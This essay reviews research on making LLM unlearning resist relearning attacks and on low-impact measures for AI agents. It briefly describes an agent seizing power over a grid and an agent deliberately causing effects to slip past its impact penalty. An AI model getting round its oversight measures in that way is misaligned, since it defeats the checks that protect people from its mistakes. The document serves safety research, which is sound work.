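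The methods that failed had moved the weights only a short Euclidean distance, and those that moved them further generally resisted relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried predicting resistance from whether accuracy collapses partway along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights, but distance was more reliable.

They then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Another trains on the retain set with a bonus for moving away from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. The noise method destroys some of what the model learned and rebuilds it from the retain set, so it may work because it resembles retraining rather than because it increases the distance.

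Some evidence from language models supports the pattern. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that moved the weights further than two common alternatives and resisted relearning better. The paper also reports that the method's changes to the model's internal representations were more localised. Which method makes the more contained change can therefore depend on whether the comparison uses weights or representations.

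### Which weights move

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, object that distance measures how far the weights move but not which weights move. They propose a score called the forget-retain alignment gap, which needs no further training to compute. Each weight gets two measures of importance:

```
F = |weight| × (size of its input on forget data) / (size of its input on retain data)
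R = |weight| × (size of its input on retain data) / (size of its input on forget data)

score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)
```

D lists the squared changes to the weights, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. A high score means the update falls mainly on weights that matter more for the forget data than for the retain data.

To avoid dividing by zero, suppose the retained input in the example is (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Then F is (1, 2) and R is (1, 0.5). The change (0, −1) scores 0.45, (−1, 0) scores −0.45 and (−0.5, −0.5) scores 0. Multiplying any of these changes by ten leaves its score the same.

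Chen and colleagues tested the score on 30 unlearned language models, made using five methods, three sizes of forget set and two versions of Llama-3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. One method, their own Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), sets selected weights to zero using the same two kinds of importance. They then trained the models further on both forget and retain data and measured how much of the forgotten text the models could reproduce again. The table gives rank correlations with this amount, so a more negative number means a better predictor of resistance.

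| Models | Distance | Distance, without FRP | Alignment gap | Alignment gap, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

FRP is built on the same idea as the score, so including it might make the score look more predictive than it is. Leaving FRP out hardly weakened the score, while distance lost most of its predictive value.

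Thirty models is a small sample, though. If they were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about −0.58 to −0.89 for the score and from 0 to −0.64 for distance. The real uncertainty is larger because the models come from only five methods. The score also separates pruning from other kinds of update much better than it ranks those other kinds. Selective Pruning, one of the four methods left after removing FRP, is also a pruning method and may account for much of the −0.74.

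Controlled comparisons strengthen the case. When FRP and Selective Pruning moved the weights almost equally far, two to three times as much forgotten text returned after Selective Pruning as after FRP, although FRP left the model less capable. When FRP and RMU left models about equally capable, 1.9 to 4.9 times as much returned after RMU as after FRP.

An experiment on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, shows that FRP can have drawbacks. It used the cybersecurity questions from WMDP and measured general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Further training in this experiment used only retain data.

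| Method | Distance moved | Hazardous questions correct | After further training | MMLU before further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 26 | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Random noise | 404 | 56.2% | 53.5% | 74.0% |
| Selective Pruning | 464 | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| FRP | 443 | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

FRP removed the most knowledge, and the model did not regain it, but general ability fell by 12 points. RMU barely reduced general ability, but the model regained most of the knowledge that had been removed. The random noise moved the weights nearly as far as FRP did. Accuracy did not rise afterwards, but only because the model had forgotten so little.

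Even FRP only slows relearning. After prolonged further training on data that included the forget set, the recoverable share of the text on the smaller Llama model rose to 0.75 for FRP and almost 1 for RMU, where 1 means full recovery. A model retrained without the forget set reached 0.37 after the same further training, so some of the increase is ordinary learning.

### Resistance and collapse

A model can also appear to resist relearning because it no longer works. To detect this, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures how much unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to each weight on three kinds of text: the forget data, related material the model should keep, and general text. A large change on general text suggests that unlearning has damaged the whole model.

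They gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same small amount of further training on part of the forget data. These are some of the results on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gets 25%:

| Method | Hazardous questions correct | After further training | General knowledge before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
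| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set, left the model close to guessing on the hazardous questions and on everything else. It looks perfectly durable only if one checks the hazardous questions alone. ATU's score also barely moved under further training, because ATU had removed nothing. None of the 11 models forgot a substantial amount, kept its general knowledge and resisted further training.

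They also found that models whose sensitivity on the forget data had changed more regained more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But a model can only regain accuracy it has lost, and on the biology questions, models regained at least 97% of the lost accuracy after each of the five methods that had removed knowledge without wrecking the model. The correlation therefore probably reflects how much each method had removed. A change in sensitivity is also not the same as distance in weights, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that larger changes last longer.

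Further training also restored related harmless knowledge. RMU had lowered accuracy on a small set of ordinary biology questions from 77.5% to 60%, and the training brought it back to 77.5%. This fits the idea that RMU had disrupted something that harmful and harmless knowledge share, though the small number of questions makes the exact figures uncertain.

### Directions that are easy to reverse

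Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the model's representations of the data to be forgotten. They ranked the directions in these representations by variance, meaning how much the representations differ along each one. A few directions accounted for most of the variance. Unlearning mainly moved the representations along these directions, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Movement along low-variance directions was smaller, but less of it was reversed.

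Using a linear approximation of training, they derive how much of the movement along a direction with variance σ² comes back after T steps of further training:

```
fraction recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)
```

Here c is a constant. If cT = 0.3, a direction with variance 9 recovers 93% of its movement, while one with variance 1 recovers 26%. With ten times as many steps, the second would recover 95%, so by this formula low variance buys time, not permanence. (The paper gives a separate argument that training signals along low-variance directions tend to cancel out, which would make full recovery harder.)

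Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the highest-variance directions from the representations before computing the forget loss. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by training the unlearned model on part of the forget set and asking it about the rest. In the table, "filtered unlearning" is an existing method that removes high-variance directions from its training updates.

| Method, WMDP cybersecurity | Hazardous questions correct | After further training | MMLU before further training |
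|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| Filtered unlearning | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| Filtered unlearning with minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last row is encouraging because it combines fairly durable forgetting with almost no loss of general ability, so the heavy loss with FRP isn't inevitable. But the new method did little for plain RMU, and most of the improvement over RMU came from the existing filter.

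Xiao and colleagues emphasise that adding their method to the filter reduced the rise in accuracy during further training from 17.0 to 5.7 points. This comparison overstates the benefit because the model with only the filter started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and its return to 25% may not reflect any recovered knowledge. Final accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it fell by 5.6 points. Removing the same number of medium-variance or random directions instead left final accuracy at about 37%, which supports their explanation.

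A second explanation is that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of an answer the model was trained to forget. Common unlearning methods mostly strengthened the neurons that lower this probability and left many that raise it intact. Further training can then restore the answer by weakening the suppressing neurons.

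Their method penalises growth in this suppression, so the model has to reduce the neurons' support for the answer instead. They tested it on facts about celebrities, using the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Every method first brought accuracy on the forgotten facts to zero. After further training on a tenth of those facts, accuracy on the rest rose to 15% with the new method and to between 18% and 68% with six others. Even training on unrelated instructions brought back some of the knowledge, raising accuracy to 13% with the new method and to between 14% and 33% with the others. The new method's advantage was therefore sometimes very small.

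### Minimal by a better measure

These results are good evidence against treating the smallest Euclidean change as the safest, but much weaker evidence against minimal intervention in general. If the distance in the two-weight example is weighted by the retained input's second-moment matrix, diag(1, 0), the three changes measure 0.25, 1 and 0, so the change that lasts is also the smallest. The penalty that Yang and colleagues use is itself a distance that increases with one kind of change but not with another.

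Evidence on low-variance directions suggests the same conclusion. A norm weighted by the second-moment matrix, like ROME's, penalises movement along high-variance directions more heavily, so minimising it favours low-variance directions, which seem to resist relearning. This is only an inference from the geometry, because Xiao and colleagues removed directions from the forget loss instead of minimising such a norm.

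The choice of weighting also matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced the importance measure in their score with one based on the Fisher metric, the correlation between score and relearning across 15 models changed from −0.92 to +0.57, so higher scores went with more relearning. The Fisher metric measures how much a weight affects the model's present predictions, which may be a poor guide to what further training will restore.

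Staying close to the original model conflicts with making the change last. The conflict disappears if the aim is instead to get close to a model retrained without the forget set, because that model has nothing to relearn from the forget set.

Another option is to measure durability directly. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up a model's excess error on the forget set during further training. An excess that starts at 0.8 adds up to 1.6 if it halves at each step, and to 8 if it falls by 10% at each step. Their method is designed to increase this total by shrinking the weights and adding noise, while also training on the retain set. They prove an upper limit on the total for convex losses, but a language model's loss is not convex, and an upper limit cannot guarantee slow relearning. A collapsed model could also score well, so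 the measure needs a separate test of general ability.

Durability can also go into the goal, with distance still deciding between the changes that achieve it:

```
minimise D(new, old), subject to: new achieves the goal, and still does after further training
```

Someone then has to specify how much further training the change must withstand, and on what data. A company that keeps its weights private and controls all later training could set a low requirement and make a small change. A developer publishing the weights of a model with hazardous knowledge would need a much stricter requirement, and might have to accept a larger change and some loss of ability.

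## Whether a distance measure can be neutral about values

So far, someone has always had to decide what to protect: which text to sample, which good behaviours to preserve, or how much further training a change must survive. Researchers working on low-impact agents hoped that a general measure would avoid most of these decisions. Krakovna and colleagues point out that listing what an agent should leave alone takes a lot of human work, and that such lists are unlikely to cover everything in a complex environment. A general measure could also limit the damage from an AI whose designers had failed to teach it what people care about.

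Turner suggested that an impact measure might even stop a powerful agent with a flawed goal "without assuming anything about the objective". Evan Hubinger, who quotes this in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, doubts that such a measure would work on a model that has learned a goal other than the intended one.

Armstrong makes a more basic objection in *Simplified preferences needed simplified preferences*. In his example, an AI has four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light, and its designers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Most people would call the yellow light low-impact and the war high-impact. Someone who cared only about preventing yellow lights would say the opposite. Nobody has such preferences, but a designer who excludes them has judged which preferences count. One commenter replied that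 a capable AI would probably not treat avoiding yellow lights as a reasonable goal. Even if so, the measure would rely on the AI's idea of a reasonable goal resembling ours.

### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a general version of this objection in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He shows that if every class of things counts as a property, any two things share the same number of properties, so counting shared properties cannot make one pair more alike than another. For example, a room might have three states: the original, one in which a robot has moved a step, and one in which a vase is broken. The original and the moved-robot state share two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. The original and the broken-vase state also share two classes. In general, any two of n things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

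A distance measure can weight properties by importance, but importance depends on who is comparing and why. In one of Goodman's examples, a spectator at an airport may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination. In another, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with red dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

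Goodman accepts that comparisons are clear enough in a narrow context, such as when a developer has specified the prompts and the divergence to use. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) draws on psychological theories of similarity to argue that Goodman's critique contains valuable insights but does not justify dismissing the concept. It seems that we can measure distance only if we decide what is important.

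### The closest possible world

Philosophers have also used something like a minimal intervention to explain statements about what would have happened. On David Lewis's account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. In other words, we suppose A happened, change as little else as possible, and see whether C happens too.

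Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, answers an objection from Kit Fine. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, assuming the button worked. But a world in which he pressed it and the signal fizzled out would be much more like ours than a devastated one, so Lewis's account seems to make the claim false.

Lewis replies that the relevant kind of closeness is not the one we would judge offhand. He compares several worlds in which Nixon presses the button, assuming that the laws of nature are deterministic:

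| World | Violations of our laws of nature | Exact match with our world |
|---|---|---|
| The signal gets through and war follows | One small one, in Nixon's brain | Until just before the press |
| Our laws hold throughout | None | Never, because even the distant past must differ |
| The signal dies on the way | Two small ones | Until just before the press |
| Every trace of the press disappears | A small one, then a vast number | Always, except around the time of the press |

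Lewis then ranks the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large, widespread violations of law comes first, which excludes the world where every trace disappears. Matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible comes second, which excludes the world where our laws always hold. Avoiding small violations comes third. The world with the war needs one small violation and the world where the signal dies needs two, so the world with the war is closer. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, even in matters that concern us greatly.

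This answers Fine's objection, but Lewis concedes that he fitted the ranking to the answers. He recommends starting from the statements we already accept and looking for a kind of similarity that makes them true, and he expects different contexts to need different weights. His method is a reasonable way to describe how people reason, and weights fitted to clear cases can still help with unclear ones. But Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that the analysis fails in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes.

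Lewis's ranking would also make a very poor safety penalty, because it places a world where pressing the button starts a nuclear war closer to the actual world than one where pressing it does no harm.

### How many states is a broken vase?

Relative reachability, the average loss of access to states, gives every state the same weight. This makes it look more neutral, but the number of states depends on how the designer describes the world. In the earlier four-state example, breaking the vase scored 0.5 because the robot lost access to the two states in which the vase was intact.

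Now suppose the designer also records which of three arrangements the flowers are in when the vase is intact, and the robot can rearrange them freely. Each intact state becomes three. The designer could instead record which of several patterns the broken pieces form on the floor, where the robot can push them around.

| Description | Intact states | Broken states | Penalty for breaking the vase |
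|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Three flower arrangements | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Three patterns of broken pieces | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 99 patterns of broken pieces | 2 | 198 | 0.01 |

The loss is the same in every row, but the penalty ranges from 0.75 to 0.01. A designer could correct this by giving the 99 patterns the combined weight of one state. Krakovna and colleagues allow such weights in their general formula, but choosing them means deciding that the pattern of the pieces doesn't matter.

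Another option is to merge all states the agent cannot tell apart, which Krakovna considers in the discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. An agent that can't perceive air molecules would treat two rooms as the same if they differed only in the positions of those molecules. But people also find some poisonous gases hard to perceive, so an agent with human-level senses might miss something vital. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI may change how it represents the world to predict it better, and designers would then lose control of the level of detail.

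Distances between activations can also depend on how the network is parameterized. In a simple network, an engineer can multiply one entry of a layer's output by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten. The network gives the same answers, but a change to that entry with the same effect is now ten times as long in the Euclidean norm. The pullback metric avoids this problem because it depends only on how predictions change. However, it treats the same change in probabilities as equally large whether the prediction concerns a lunch menu or a dose of insulin.

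### Goals drawn at random

Attainable utility, which measures how well the agent could still do at other goals, replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Turner and colleagues drew these goals at random, and five were enough in one gridworld. Random sampling avoids choosing particular goals, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

In a simple case, each goal concerns one randomly chosen feature of the world, and one feature is whether the vase is intact. The chance that at least one of five goals concerns the vase is 41% with ten features and 0.5% with 1,000. Krakovna's main concern in the same discussion is that most random goals in the real world would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. The gridworld result is therefore weak evidence about larger worlds, where a random goal is less likely to involve anything people value. Drawing only from goals people might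 plausibly have would help, but would use information about human values.

### Common features and vital ones

The second-moment matrix gives a direction more weight the more often and the more strongly typical text activates it. Rare behaviours therefore get little protection, even if they are vital, although weightings based on data might seem more objective because they come from measurements of typical text.

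Two directions might serve a steering goal equally well, so that q = (1, 1). The first is constantly active in ordinary text, while the second is active on only one prompt in 10,000, when the model refuses to help someone build a weapon. If both are equally strong when active, M is diag(1, 0.0001), and the smallest step under M that raises the score by 1 is about (0.0001, 0.9999). Almost all of the change is in the direction used for refusals. Even if that direction were ten times as strong during refusals, it would still account for 99% of the step.

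Nguyen and colleagues make the choice explicit in COAST, their steering method. They give each feature f an importance w(f), which can reflect a particular task or user, and build the matrix from the average of w(f)ffᵀ. In the example, a developer who multiplied the weight on refusals by 90,000 would get M = diag(1, 9), and the step would become (0.9, 0.1).

Setting every w(f) to 1 would not make the measure neutral. Nguyen and colleagues point out that features cluster, so a step towards a cluster changes many features at once and counts as a larger change. As with states, the result also depends on which features the researcher lists. If the list contains three nearly identical features for cats and one for refusals, the direction for cats gets about three times the weight of the direction for refusals.

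Protecting common features is a sensible default if all mistakes are about equally bad, because mistakes in common features then do the most total harm. A developer who thinks some rare mistakes are much worse has to account for this through w(f) or by adding more of the relevant prompts to the sample.

### A kilogram of oxygen and a kilogram of poison

Lindner and colleagues argue that existing measures of deviation still need some notion of value. Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward for production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Mass is easy to measure objectively, but if one reaction releases ten kilograms of oxygen and another releases one kilogram of poison for the same output, the AI will choose the second.

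Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help. A heavy penalty shuts the plant down, and a light one leaves the poisonous reaction as the better choice. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if this cost nothing.

Attainable utility can distinguish good changes from bad ones if the designer chooses suitable auxiliary goals. Lindner and colleagues reply that the designer must then specify goals that work in every state the agent might reach, which brings back the original risk of leaving something out.

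### Reading preferences from the state of the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes inferring the weights instead, because people have usually been acting in an environment before a robot arrives, and the state of the environment already reflects what they want. If a vase is still intact in a busy room, its owner has probably been avoiding the vase.

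For example, suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on 20% of trips across the room, while a careful person would almost never break it. After ten trips by the person who didn't care, the vase would be intact only 11% of the time. An intact vase is therefore about nine times as likely if the person is careful.

Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies this reasoning to many features at once. It assumes that a person called Alice had a reward θ·f(s), where f(s) lists the features of a state and θ gives their weights. It also assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chose the better action. For any θ, it computes the probability of the observed state s₀ by adding up every history that could have led there:

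```
P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀
```

RLSP looks for the θ that makes this probability highest, adjusted for a prior. The robot then maximises Alice's inferred reward plus a multiple of the reward it was given. Shah and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds, where the given reward usually left out something that mattered:

| World | No penalty | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
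|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect, no reward given | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions it | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
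| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

With the penalty for changed features, the robot broke the moving train to keep the train's position the same. In the battery world, one battery was missing and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. The other penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery because they included no information about whether Alice would approve.

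The last row shows the main weakness of the approach. Alice never went near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that Alice cared about it. RLSP did avoid the vase when Alice's starting point was uncertain, because some possible routes then passed it. The method also needs an estimate of how long Alice had been acting. When the estimate was too long, RLSP still inferred what to avoid but got worse at inferring tasks, since someone who collects two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples much.

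These are good results for a method that needs no new human input, but the worlds were tiny, and the researchers supplied the features and each world's rules. Choosing the features requires a judgement about what could matter. Krakovna and colleagues also expect the method to cause interference in changing environments, because it uses the starting state as its reference point.

RLSP can also miss things that people value but did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. An environment mostly reflects the preferences of whoever controls it, so the layout of an office may reveal more about its managers' preferences than its cleaners'. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the initial state as one kind of evidence about preferences, alongside others such as explicit rewards and punishments. Combining these kinds of evidence could fill some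 of the gaps.

### Excluding only catastrophes

Defenders of general measures can accept most of this and still reply that a rough measure might be good enough to rule out catastrophes. Krakovna argues in the discussion of impact measures that neutrality isn't important in itself, but that designing the measure should be easier than teaching an AI human values in full. RLSP plausibly meets that standard.

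Armstrong agrees that it should be easier, although he expects choosing the values to be the hardest part of designing a measure. In his example, people with very different moral and political views can agree that an agent shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about convection currents. This seems right, and it is a strong reason not to treat all value judgements as equally contentious.

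The reply works only if catastrophes score clearly higher than the useful things we want the agent to do. This is plausible when the catastrophe involves gaining power. An agent that took over an electricity grid could do better at almost any goal, so the measure might detect the change even if its auxiliary goals were badly chosen. It is less plausible for a disaster that gives the agent no new abilities, such as a leak of poison from the chemical plant.

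Shah doubts that a measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI useful. Wei Dai adds in the same discussion that an AI safeguarded only against catastrophes would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget, because it could still cause lesser harms. Using one would make sense only where the benefits justified that risk, such as in work to reduce the chance of human extinction.

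Designers would also need to find a safe penalty strength without causing a catastrophe during the search. Lindner and colleagues warn that the usual method of starting with a high penalty and lowering it can skip the safe range. For example, if an agent does nothing above 1.2 and causes serious harm below 1.1, lowering the strength from 1.5 to 1.0 in one step would skip the safe values between 1.1 and 1.2 and make the agent dangerous.

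Finally, the measure has to be hard for an agent to get around. A useful measure probably has to ignore the unpredictable effects that almost any action has, but Krakovna points out in the same discussion that an agent might then cause such effects deliberately. Krakovna suggests limiting how well the agent can model the consequences of its actions, which would also make the agent less useful.
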